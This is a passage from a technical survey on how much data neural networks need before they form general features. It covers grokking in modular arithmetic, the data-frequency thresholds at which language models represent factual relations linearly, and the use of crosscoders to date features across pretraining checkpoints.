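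To check the premise, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with $p=113$. They trained some networks on random labels to force them to memorise. To get the general circuit, they used large data sets and kept only networks in which the trigonometric form accounted for over 95% of the size of the scores. The norm needed for a given score rose with the number of examples in the memorising networks and stayed flat in those with the general circuit, although it varied a lot between random seeds.

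### Taking data away from a network that generalises

The theory also predicts that a network that has already grokked will go back to memorising if it continues training on a data set below the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 questions and then continued on a small subset. Although the general circuit answers every question in the subset correctly, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero on small subsets, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The drop was steep and happened at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. Most of nine further tasks gave similar results.

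A network that starts at the solution moves away from it if trained on too little data, as in the Bayes-optimal simulations with informed initialisation.

A network that starts from random weights needs more data. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples each, looking for cases where the two circuits were evenly matched. At least six ended with partial test accuracy, including one at 83%. Another network, trained on 1,532 examples, stayed near 55% for 10 million steps before jumping to 100%.

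In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used a nearly identical transformer with the same optimiser settings. With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, test accuracy stayed below 50%. With about 2,000, the network memorised the training data within 500 steps and generalised after about 3,500. With much more data, it generalised after about 500 steps, almost as soon as it had memorised.

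| Experiment with $p=113$ | Starting weights | Steps | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues, retraining | general circuit | until convergence | 800–1,000 for about 70% accuracy |
| Varma and colleagues, from scratch | random | up to tens of millions | roughly 1,500–2,000 |
| Zhu and colleagues, from scratch | random | about 3,500 | about 2,000 |

The same task therefore has several thresholds, depending on where training starts and how long it lasts. In the retraining experiments, Varma and colleagues found that networks starting from the general circuit always reached a lower training loss than networks starting from random weights, so training from scratch had missed a better solution. They call the critical size "an oversimplified concept" because the starting weights affect which circuits form.

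The measured threshold also depends on training time. Zhu and colleagues trained a network on 1,532 examples that succeeded after 18 million steps, while another with nearly as much data, 1,500 examples, failed. A researcher who stopped after a few thousand steps would place the threshold near 2,000.

A Bayes-optimal threshold would depend on what the learner already knows. If it knew that the symbols stood for addition modulo 113, but not which symbol was which number, there would be $113!/112$ possible tables, or about 606 bits of uncertainty. Each answer provides at most 6.8 bits, so this learner would need at least 89 examples. The retrained transformers lost the circuit even with several times that many examples. They could also fit their data by memorising it, an option the ideal learner's prior knowledge would rule out.

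Zhu and colleagues also produced grokking in a network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, by multiplying the starting weights by ten and using weak weight decay. Test accuracy stayed near chance (50%) for about 350,000 steps and then jumped to about 87%. Accuracy rose gradually with data size, however, from about 67% on small subsets to about 80% on larger ones. On Yelp reviews, cutting the data set to a tenth lowered performance by only about 5%. Zhu and colleagues define the critical size as the smallest data set that reaches a chosen test accuracy, so when accuracy rises this gradually, the critical size depends heavily on the accuracy chosen. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues could explain the gradual rise if classifying reviews relies on many small units that each need a different amount of data.

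### A phase transition among neurons

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, analyze the posterior over the weights instead of comparing the efficiency of two circuits. They assume that noisy training continues until the weights follow this posterior. In a wide network, each neuron's weights then behave like an independent draw from one distribution, whose shape depends on the whole network's remaining error.

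Let $\Phi$ be a neuron's projection onto the target feature. As the amount of data grows, the distribution of $\Phi$ goes through three stages:

- At first it has a single peak at zero, which widens slightly, as in the Gaussian feature learning described earlier.
- At the transition, two more peaks appear near $\Phi=1$ and $\Phi=-1$. Some neurons now carry the feature, while the others remain near zero.
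- With still more data, the peak at zero becomes negligible and all neurons carry the feature.

The middle stage covers a range of data sizes because each neuron that learns the feature reduces the error that drives other neurons to learn it. Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapour condensing into water in a closed container, where each droplet lowers the pressure and so slows the formation of more droplets.

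Their first example is a teacher with one hidden direction and the output $\mathrm{He}_1(s)+\epsilon\,\mathrm{He}_3(s)$, where $s$ is the input's projection onto that direction. The student learns the linear part early. For $\epsilon=-0.3$, the theory predicts that it begins to learn the cubic part when

$$u=\frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4\,d\,N}\approx30.2 ,$$

where $N$ is the student's width, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $\sigma_a^2$ a constant that controls the size of the output weights. They trained 200 networks with $d=150$, $N=700$ and $n=3{,}000$ at several noise levels. With these values and the output-weight constant they used, the formula gives a transition at $\sigma^2\approx0.18$. The cubic part of the trained networks' output did begin to grow near 0.18, and the change was sharper in larger networks. By their estimate, a network that learned no features would need about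 half a million examples to learn this part.

The theory correctly predicted the noise level at which the threshold occurs. In the theory, $n$ and $\sigma^2$ matter only through their ratio, so a noise variance of 0.36 should require 6,000 examples, but the experiments did not test this by changing $n$ alone. A second set of experiments kept 600 examples and varied the student's width. The new peaks appeared as the student narrowed from 2,800 neurons to 700, and the narrowest networks also showed the delayed drop in test loss typical of grokking.

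For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues analysed how a network with squared activations learns from the complete table, so their theory has no held-out questions and no data threshold. They also added an unusual weight penalty to separate the equations for different frequencies. By symmetry, every frequency then has the same transition. They solved the equations numerically for $p=401$ and found that the middle stage began at a noise variance of about 0.227 and ended at about 0.175, with the remaining error falling by about 30% in between. They did not train networks on this task, but the predicted weights have the cosine form that Gromov found in trained networks.

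### How the threshold grows with the table

A network whose hidden neurons stay close to their random starting weights behaves like a kernel method. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that such a learner needs a constant fraction of all $p^2$ questions, and that a network that learns features needs fewer.

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, derives how many are enough to keep the Fourier features stable. In the first stage of training, the output layer fits the training answers using the random hidden neurons. This produces an error signal that drives each hidden neuron uphill on the function

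$$\mathcal E(\mathbf w)=\tfrac12\,\big\|\tilde{\mathbf Y}^{\top}\sigma(\mathbf X\mathbf w)\big\|^2 .$$

The rows of $\mathbf X$ are the training questions, and the rows of $\tilde{\mathbf Y}$ are the answers with their average subtracted. The function is large when a neuron's activation correlates with particular answers. Tian proves that, with the complete table, a squared activation and an odd modulus $M$, every peak of the function is a single frequency. The features found in trained networks are therefore the points where this climb ends.

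Removing questions distorts the function. Tian's theorem says that the peaks for modular addition survive, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of randomly chosen questions is at least a constant times

$$M\ln(M/\delta).$$

For a fixed $\delta$, the fraction of the table needed shrinks roughly as $(\ln M)/M$. If $M$ doubles from 71 to 142, the table becomes four times as large, but the number of entries needed, which scales roughly as $M\ln M$, becomes only about 2.3 times as large. Tian trained networks with 2,048 hidden neurons on tables of many sizes, with 20 seeds each, and the boundary between memorising and generalising closely followed the predicted curve.

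The theorem does not specify the constant factor multiplying $M\ln M$. For $M=127$, $M\ln M$ is about 615, but in one experiment with 3,225 examples the outcome still depended on the learning rate. Adam found the frequencies with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorised with 0.005. Tian's explanation is that near the boundary there are peaks for both frequencies and memorisation, and the memorising peaks are higher, so large steps can carry a neuron away from a frequency. In the toy model of superposition, by contrast, larger steps helped training find the better solution, so no general rule links step size to the amount of data needed.

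The theorem also shows that enough data preserves the features, but it doesn't prove that less data destroys them. It is still the most useful of these accounts for predicting the data threshold, because once one measurement has fixed the constant for a given training procedure, it predicts how the threshold changes with the size of the table. None of the accounts predicted the figures of roughly 1,000 and 2,000 examples for $p=113$ before the experiments.

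In one set of experiments, networks needed more data when there were more possible answers, even though the table stayed the same size. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained an 11,856-parameter transformer to compute $ab+cd$ from four digits, which gives 10,000 possible questions for any modulus. With 1,000 training examples, all three networks generalised for modulus 7, but none of five did for modulus 10. For modulus 10, four of ten networks generalised with 2,000 examples, and all ten did with 3,000. This is compatible with Tian's result, where the required fraction falls because the table itself grows.

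Near the threshold, tiny numerical differences can change whether a run succeeds. When Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order of additions and hence the rounding, 49 of 300 runs switched between success and failure, though the overall success rate did not detectably change. A threshold estimated from one run per data size is therefore unreliable. Ootani also found that networks that generalised did not arrange their digit embeddings in the expected circle, so high test accuracy does not prove that a network has formed the standard circuit.

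### Predicting the delay

Several studies from 2026 measured how long grokking takes. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained fully connected networks in 384 configurations and fitted the time to generalise with

$$T\propto H^{-0.27}D^{-2.04}\eta^{-0.50}\lambda^{-0.64},$$

where $H$ is the width, $D$ the fraction of the table in the training set, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Doubling the data makes grokking about four times as fast, and doubling the width only 1.2 times.

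A power law of this kind gives a finite training time for any amount of data, so it cannot locate the point where generalisation stops. Kataria's smallest data sets also contained 30% of the table, well above the 12–16% at which the transformers with $p=113$ had difficulty. The formula predicts that going from 2,000 examples to 1,532 should lengthen training by a factor of 1.7, but the two transformers described above took about 3,500 steps with the larger data set and 18 million with the smaller. The slower run was a hand-picked example, but Varma and colleagues also note that the time grows faster than exponentially as the data set shrinks.

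Fewer than 60% of Kataria's networks with a weight decay of 0.1 generalised within 150,000 steps, compared with nearly all of those at 1 or above. Weaker decay also slows generalisation, so this result is compatible with the claim that the critical size is independent of weight decay. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives a delay inversely proportional to both the weight decay $\lambda$ and the learning rate $\eta$, a stronger dependence than Kataria measured. According to *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), networks grok when their weight norm has fallen to a nearly fixed value. With a weight decay of 3, this value stayed near 49 across a tenfold range of learning rates, while the time to grok varied sevenfold. The value changes with the weight decay and with $p$, so it must be measured separately for each set-up.

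Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, predicted which transformers show a delay. They worked mainly with modular division and trained on half of each table. For each model size, they measured the time to generalise and the time to memorise an equal amount of random data. Small models generalised faster than they memorised and showed no delay, even when they had ample capacity to memorise. The delay became consistent at a model size about 32% smaller than the size at which the two times were equal.

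Song and Ye extrapolated from tables with $p$ up to 139 that no model size would show a consistent delay for $p$ above 168. They found five exceptions, at primes up to 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. The forecast was roughly right for these new cases, but it concerns the delay, not the data needed to form the circuit. The small models also show that a network can reach the general solution without memorising the training set first.

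### Memorisation or a mixture of frequencies?

Networks trained on too little modular arithmetic mostly fail on new questions, unlike students in the universal phase, which predict usefully from mixtures. The task explains much of the difference. If $b$ is random, every answer is equally likely whatever $a$ is, so neither number alone helps. The labels have no simple part that a network could learn from little data. The same is true of a teacher with a purely cubic activation, for which the theory also predicts no stage where mixtures are useful. Modular addition is therefore a poor test of the claim that such a stage comes first.

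A network that memorises its training data can still generalise a little. Varma and colleagues mention networks that give the same answer to $a+b$ and $b+a$. Such a network would need none of the Fourier features, but if trained on 12% of the table it would get about 12% of the unseen sums right, compared with 0.9% by guessing.

When there is enough data, frequencies begin to form before test accuracy improves. According to He and colleagues, the frequencies are already present during the memorising stage but are mixed with noise, which weight decay later removes. In one run that Varma and colleagues examined, training accuracy was perfect by step 200. By step 1,500 the general circuit contributed more to the correct answers' scores than the memorising circuit did, but the test loss began to fall only around step 3,500. Their measure tends to overstate the general circuit's share, so the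 exact step at which it overtook the memorising circuit is uncertain.

The network's internals also change more gradually with data size than its accuracy does. In the retrained networks, the ratio of the general circuit's contribution to the memorising circuit's rose steadily, over six orders of magnitude, as the data set grew. Networks near the threshold therefore use both circuits to answer, which is different from mixing several target features.

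Plain memorisation is the best-supported description of networks trained on far less data than the threshold, but the evidence is indirect. Tian proves that memorisation is optimal in an extreme case where all training questions have the same answer. In that case, a neuron with a squared activation stores a single question, and one with ReLU covers several. Varma and colleagues could not identify the memorising algorithm, so they counted everything outside the trigonometric form as memorisation. That form only includes terms in which $a$, $b$ and the answer share one frequency, so if a neuron blended two frequencies, the terms combining them would count as memorisation too. Distinguishing blending from memorisation would require examining the frequencies in individual neurons of networks trained on, say, 500 examples, and checking whether the same blends appear when the labels are random.

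## Factual relations in language models: how often a fact must be seen

A network that learns modular addition trains only on sums, whereas in a language model's training text each fact appears among billions of unrelated sentences. Some facts appear thousands of times and others almost never. When the training text is public, researchers can count these mentions and check whether the model represents common facts differently from rare ones.

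They usually group facts into relations. The relation "has the capital", for example, links a subject (France) to an object (Paris).

### One linear map for a whole relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a model gets from subject to object in what amounts to a single linear step. Take the prompt "The capital of France is". Let $\mathbf s$ be the activations at the word "France" in a middle layer, and $\mathbf o$ the final activations that determine the next word. The many nonlinear layers in between compute some function $\mathbf o=F(\mathbf s)$. The proposed approximation is

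$$F(\mathbf s)\approx\beta W\mathbf s+\mathbf b,$$

with the same $W$ and $\mathbf b$ for every country. To find them, Hernandez and colleagues took eight example subjects $\mathbf s_i$ and computed the Jacobian $J_i$ for each, which is the matrix that describes how a small change in $\mathbf s$ changes $\mathbf o$. They then averaged:

$$W=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}J_i,\qquad \mathbf b=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big(F(\mathbf s_i)-J_i\mathbf s_i\big).$$

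This map averages eight tangent approximations. The average alone underestimates how much the output changes, so the map includes a factor $\beta$ greater than 1 to compensate. The map comes from the model's own derivatives, so it has less opportunity than a trained probe to learn the answers itself.

One way to score the map is faithfulness, which is how often it gives the same next word as the full model. The causality score tests whether the model's answer really depends on the structure that the map describes. To make the model answer "Rome" for France, one runs the map backwards and computes the change

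$$\Delta\mathbf s=W^{-1}(\mathbf o_{\rm Italy}-\mathbf o_{\rm France}).$$

Researchers then add $\Delta\mathbf s$ to the activations for France and let the model finish. The edit succeeds if the model now outputs "Rome". In practice $W$ is too close to singular to invert exactly, so researchers use an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of $W$.

In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of 47 relations. For some others, Hernandez and colleagues found no usable linear map even though the model answered correctly. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods tested exceeded 6% faithfulness on this relation.

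### Co-occurrence thresholds

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether the training text explains these differences. They used 24 of the 25 factual relations in the same data set, dropping the continents of landmarks because 74% of the answers were Antarctica. For each relation, they counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, then averaged the counts over the pairs. A sequence that contains both France and Paris counts even without a statement that Paris is the capital.

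They applied this to two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose developers published the training text in order. They examined eight checkpoints of each, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training. For GPT-J they had only the finished model and counts over whole documents. They fitted every checkpoint's maps on the same eight examples, whether or not the model answered them correctly. They counted a relation as nearly linear if its causality score was above 0.9.

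| Model | Average co-occurrences needed for a nearly linear map |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

Relations above the threshold consistently had high causality scores, and some below it did too. In the OLMo models, causality correlated more strongly with subject-object co-occurrence (0.82) than with subject frequency (0.66) or object frequency (0.59).

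The thresholds held at every checkpoint. If a relation passed 1,000 co-occurrences within the first 41 billion tokens, OLMo-7B very likely already had a linear map for it. This helps separate the effects of data and training time, which grow together in a single run. A relation that reaches the threshold at 41 billion tokens has had about a fiftieth of the training of one that reaches it at 2 trillion. If the number of training steps were the main obstacle, the linear map for the more common relation should have formed some time after the relation reached the threshold. With only 24 relations there are few such comparisons, but they suggest that data matters more than training time.

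Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require retraining models on altered text. They also tried to predict frequencies in the training data from the maps. For objects alone, about 70% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true frequency. For subject-object pairs, the predictions were hardly better than always guessing the average. The evidence for a close link between co-occurrence and linearity therefore concerns whole relations, and there is much less support for the link in individual facts.

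### Are common relations only easier to detect?

Merullo and colleagues say it is unclear whether common concepts are more often linear or just easier to identify with current methods. The Jacobian method does miss some linear structure. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to reproduce the model's answer probabilities for questions about a sentence, such as which tense it is in. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe matched the model's answers on language and tense with scores above 0.9 out of 1, while the Jacobian method failed on both. The two methods did about equally well on truthfulness. However, the probe had thousands of training examples and only a few possible answers. Valer and colleagues also did not examine how often anything occurred in the model's training text.

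*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link with frequency than Merullo and colleagues did, across 28 factual relations in OLMo 3 7B. The rank correlation between co-occurrence and faithfulness was 0.46, lower than the 0.57 for the object's frequency alone. The study used faithfulness instead of causality and counted co-occurrence by whole document, so it is not a direct replication. Merullo and colleagues had avoided faithfulness because it can be high when a model gives the same answer for most subjects.

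Rohweder and colleagues also identified several reasons for high or low scores that have nothing to do with how much the model has learned:

- With few possible answers, a map can be right by elimination. Faithfulness was 92% for the continents of landmarks but 7% for people's fathers, where nearly every answer is different.
- The scores compare only the first token of the answer. When asked which university a person attended, the model answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map that repeats this word counts as faithful.
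- A rare name may not identify the intended subject. The actor Rolf Thommessen shares his surname with a law firm, and the activations at his name were closer to the firm.

Rare people and companies often have distinctive answers and ambiguous names, which could produce part of the correlation with frequency. But these problems can't explain why the score for a single relation rises between checkpoints, because its names and possible answers stay the same. A successful causal edit is also hard to dismiss as an artefact of detection, because it changes the model's answer. The objection is stronger where no map appears, because a low score may mean either that the model has no linear structure for the relation or that eight tangent approximations were too crude to find it.

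Rohweder and colleagues offer another explanation. They ranked the words a model associates with a subject, using the prompt "[subject] is known for", which names no relation. They then checked how high this ranking placed the answer the model gives when asked about the relation, whether or not that answer is correct. The ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. Frequent co-occurrence may therefore matter because it makes the object strongly associated with the subject, so that a linear map can pick it out.

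### Right answers without a linear map

Accuracy and linearity usually agree, and the clearest exception is the relation between stars and their constellations. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causal edits succeeded only 44% of the time. On average, a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times in the training data.

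In the blended stage of the teacher-student model, blends work because many features contribute to the same label. The constellation result looks similar, but each star's constellation is a separate fact, so a mixture of other stars' constellations would not give the right answer 84% of the time.

The model may instead store each star's constellation separately, in which case we would have no reason to expect the Jacobians of eight stars to predict the model's answer for a ninth. The relation between companies and their chief executives fits this explanation even better, because each company has its own answer and no map worked at all. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that such sets of names are too large for a model to encode linearly in one layer, so it uses a more complicated procedure across several layers.

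Facts that are stored separately can still have linear directions. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) analyses a one-layer transformer in which each subject's vector is a sum of attribute vectors, and a small nonlinear network selects the attribute that the relation specifies. The sum is a composite, like the red square in the opening section, though it looks like a mixture. The model has already resolved every attribute in it, so more data would not split it.

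A simpler explanation may be that models get the constellation from the star's name. One star in the data set is "rho01 Cnc", and Cnc is the standard abbreviation for the constellation Cancer. A model could expand the abbreviation using a rule learned from other stars, even if it had never seen this star and "Cancer" together. Neither Merullo and colleagues nor Rohweder and colleagues tested this. If so, the count of 21 co-occurrences greatly understates the relevant training data, and the high accuracy comes partly from expanding abbreviations. Scoring stars with and without an abbreviation in their names separately would test this explanation.

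Other relations don't show a blended stage either. In the final OLMo-7B model, causality and five-example accuracy differed by 11 percentage points on average. Where they diverged earlier in training, the linear map sometimes came first, whereas in the theory useful predictions come before the features. At one checkpoint, the relation between foods and their countries of origin had a causality score of 65% and an accuracy of 42%.

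Rohweder and colleagues did find errors that resemble blending, but in the map rather than the model. They tested the map on the capitals of 22 countries for which the model itself answered correctly. The map gave the correct capital for 7 of the 9 countries from the original data set, but for only 5 of the 13 added countries, which are rarer in text. For Morocco and Ivory Coast it gave Paris, a city strongly associated with both. A relation can therefore be linear for common subjects but not for rare ones, and a single score for the relation hides this difference.

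### A fixed number of occurrences

In the teacher-student model, every feature affects every label, but a fact matters only in the small part of the text that concerns it. Nguyen and Barbier's threshold formula suggests what should happen in that case, though the following argument is an extrapolation they do not make themselves.

Suppose that feature $i$ affects the label in only a fraction $p$ of the $n$ examples, and that the learner can tell which ones, as it can when a sentence names France. The other examples contain no information about the feature, so $np$ takes the place of $n$ in the threshold condition:

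$$\frac{(np/d)\,v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}>\lambda_\sigma\qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad np>\frac{\lambda_\sigma\,d\,(\Delta+\varepsilon)}{v_i^2}.$$

The right-hand side does not contain $p$, so for a given strength and noise level, the learner needs a fixed number of relevant occurrences, and the total text it needs is proportional to $1/p$. With a threshold of 1,000 occurrences, a pair that occurs once in 100 million tokens needs 100 billion tokens of text. The star pairs, with 21 occurrences in 2 trillion tokens, would need about 95 trillion.

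The result changes if the learner can't tell which examples are relevant. When each example carries only a weak signal, the feature acts like one that is always present with strength $pv_i$. The condition depends on the square of this strength, and so on $p^2$. The number of occurrences needed therefore grows as $1/p$, so rarer facts would have to be seen more times.

The thresholds for the OLMo models fit the version with a fixed number, because they hold for relations of very different frequency. They also suggest that the count for each fact matters more than the total for the relation. The data set has about 24 countries with capitals and over 800 landmarks with countries. At 1,000 co-occurrences per pair, that is 24,000 occurrences for one relation and more than 800,000 for the other. (Training text will also contain pairs that are not in the data set.)

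The quantization model described earlier assumes that learning takes a fixed number of relevant examples, whereas here that requirement follows from the formula. But the formula does not give the number 1,000, because nobody knows the quantities in it for a language model, including the strength $v_i$ of a single mention. The linear map is also not a hidden direction of the kind the formula describes.

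### How much one occurrence teaches

Some mentions of a fact are much more informative than others, but the formula treats all relevant examples as equal. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia after labelling which person, place or thing each phrase refers to, including pronouns and nicknames. The number of passages that mention both subject and answer predicted the models' accuracy better than how often either one was mentioned or how popular it was. Among facts mentioned more than ten times, those that the model answered correctly had a slightly larger share of passages that named both explicitly. This fits the idea that a model learns less from a mention when the subject or answer is harder to identify.

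Still, frequency was far from fully determining which facts a model knew. Gottesman and colleagues compared successive checkpoints and found that the largest model newly learned about 8% of facts with 1 to 10 mentions and forgot about 5% of those with more than 1,000, whereas the ideal learner in the theory never forgets. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which each exposure to an invented fact produced a small gain that faded unless the fact came up again. If gains generally fade this way, the time between mentions matters as well as their number.

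Varied examples also help. According to *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on one repeated statement could often give an approximately correct answer, but were worse at applying the fact than models that had seen varied examples. Counts of a name in the text don't measure this variety, and they are also imprecise. In tests by Gottesman and colleagues, when a case-insensitive search for names and aliases returned many passages, only 27% of them were about the intended subject.

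### Abrupt or merely steep?

Merullo and colleagues average over all the facts in a relation, so their results can't show whether a model learns a single fact suddenly. Experiments with invented facts can at least control how often the model sees each fact. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, inserted biographies of 20,000 fictitious people into 1 billion tokens of web text and trained a small model (42.5 million parameters) on the mixture. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. The model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer, and its recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures.

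That is steep, but it isn't a jump. The model might still learn individual facts abruptly, at different points. In the formula, the number of occurrences needed is proportional to $1/v_i^2$, so a roughly threefold spread in strength would spread the jumps over a tenfold range of exposures. The strengths might not differ that much here, since all the biographies used the same sentence templates.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar curve for models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about invented facts rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. OLMo-7B's threshold of 1,000 is a different measure, since it concerns linear maps and counts passages that may not state the fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues that there may be no definite point at which a model has learned a fact, partly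 because other facts can help the model guess. It instead treats recall as a function of the number of encounters.

Lu and Zhang also showed that the number of exposures needed depends on how the model is trained. When they used 4-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit, the model needed 1.52 times as many exposures for the same recall, although its overall loss was only about 2% worse. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, random noise of the same size had the same effect as the lower precision. Its role resembles that of noise in the threshold formula, but it comes from the training procedure rather than the data. Two models with nearly the same loss on the same text can therefore differ in which rare facts they know.

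### Model size and competition for capacity

Another set of experiments strongly contradicts the idea that a model learns a fact after a fixed number of occurrences. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies with web text in different proportions. The exposures in the first row below follow from their training set-up.

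| Model size | Biographies' share of the text | Exposures per biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 40% | about 100 | 80% |
| 410 million | 20% | about 200 | near zero |
| 70 million | 20% | about 3,000 | near zero |

The 410-million-parameter model learned most of the biographies after 100 exposures in one mixture but almost none after 200 in another. Accuracy also rose abruptly as the share of biographies in the text increased, and was still near zero at 30%.

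Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model lowers its loss most by storing whatever helps with the most predictions per bit. If a fact is relevant to a fraction $f$ of predictions, storing one bit of it lowers the expected loss by about $f$. The model could use the same bit to predict web text better. If the loss on web text falls with model size $M$ as $M^{-\alpha}$, the benefit of one more bit there is proportional to $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The fact is worth storing only if its frequency exceeds

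$$f_{\rm thres}\propto M^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

All the biographies in a mixture were equally frequent, so they became worth storing at the same point. In a separate experiment with biographies of unequal frequency, the threshold fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. The explanation also led Gu and colleagues to a remedy. They removed half of the biographies but kept the total share of biographies in the mixture the same, so each remaining one appeared twice as often, and accuracy rose from near zero to 37%.

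This is a threshold in frequency, and more text of the same kind barely helps. It is closer to the critical width in the toy model of superposition than to a Bayes-optimal threshold, because a Bayes-optimal learner has no capacity limit. The two kinds of threshold can coexist. Capacity would determine which facts a model has room to store, and the number of occurrences would determine when it learns them. The OLMo results show no sign of a frequency limit among relations that reached 1,000 co-occurrences, perhaps because such facts are common enough for models of that size to store.

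Capacity could also explain why OLMo-1B needed about four times as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B. The Bayes-optimal formula can't account for this difference because it contains only the teacher's properties. With an exponent of 1.15, a sevenfold difference in size should change the threshold frequency by a factor of about nine. Gottesman and colleagues found that larger models mainly gained facts with at least 100 mentions and hardly improved on rarer ones, so size alone does not make up for too few occurrences.

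## Tracking features across training checkpoints with sparse dictionaries

To test for a linear relation, researchers have to choose the relation in advance. With a sparse dictionary, they can fit the directions first and then interpret each one from the texts that activate it. If they fit the dictionary to several checkpoints of one training run, they can also estimate when each direction appeared.

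### Dating a feature by its decoder vector

The most common kind of sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder. For an activation vector $\mathbf a$, it computes a strength $f_i$ for each entry in the dictionary and rebuilds the vector from the active entries:

$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf e_i\cdot\mathbf a+b_i),\qquad \hat{\mathbf a}=\mathbf c+\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf d_i .$$

Training adjusts the encoder vectors $\mathbf e_i$, the decoder vectors $\mathbf d_i$ and the constants to minimise

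$$\|\mathbf a-\hat{\mathbf a}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\|\mathbf d_i\| .$$

The penalty raises the training loss for every active entry, so only a few are active at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million entries on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token. Researchers usually call the entries features, though an entry may not match anything the model uses.

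Separate autoencoders for each checkpoint are hard to compare, because nothing ties entry 500 in one to entry 500 in another. A crosscoder fits a single dictionary to all the checkpoints. It reads the activations $\mathbf a^t$ of every checkpoint $t$ on the same token, computes one shared set of strengths, and rebuilds each checkpoint's activations with separate decoder vectors:

$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_t\mathbf e_i^t\cdot\mathbf a^t+b_i\Big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf a}^t=\mathbf c^t+\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf d_i^t .$$

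The length of $\mathbf d_i^t$ shows how strongly entry $i$ is present at checkpoint $t$. Suppose that the model's activations at that checkpoint have a component of size $s$ along the entry's direction, and that the entry contributes an amount $r=f_i\|\mathbf d_i^t\|$. The cost is $(s-r)^2+\lambda r$, which is lowest at

$$r=\max(s-\lambda/2,\;0).$$

The decoder vector therefore shrinks to zero both where the feature is absent and where it is present but weak. As a result, a feature that grows steadily from the start of training seems to begin only when $s$ passes $\lambda/2$.

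Sharing activation strengths across checkpoints can also make a feature seem to form earlier than it did. Suppose an early checkpoint represents two concepts with one blended direction, and later checkpoints separate them. The encoder can use the later activations to tell the concepts apart, so the crosscoder may have an entry for each. At the early checkpoint, both entries' decoder vectors then have full length and point the same way. To rule this out, researchers need to compare the directions of different entries within a checkpoint, or train a probe on that checkpoint alone.

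### When features appear in pretraining

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, open models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. The checkpoints run from step 0 to step 143,000, and 20 of them come before step 10,000. The largest crosscoder had 98,304 dictionary entries.

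Some entries were present in the untrained network and faded during training. Most of the others began to grow around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, or 0.7% of training. Some of these grew abruptly and others gradually, and most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

Simple features tended to appear first. Dictionary entries that respond to the preceding token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction entries, which help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. When a language model rated the complexity of 100 random entries, the ratings correlated at 0.31 with the step at which each entry peaked, so complexity explains only about a tenth of the variation in timing. In the theory, a network learns features in order of strength rather than complexity, and complex patterns may also be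 rarer.

The training loss fell quickly before step 1,000, while the model's predictions came to match the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. As in the universal phase, useful predictions came before most of the features. But pair frequencies are closer to the linear term that a student learns first, and are not a mixture of the features that appear later.

Entries that share a direction early and separate later would be a better sign of blending. Ge and colleagues calculated a measure that counts two equally long entries with the same direction as half a dimension each. Its total fell and then rose around step 1,000. Blends that later separated could produce this pattern, but Ge and colleagues attribute it to compression of the initial features, which makes room for new ones.

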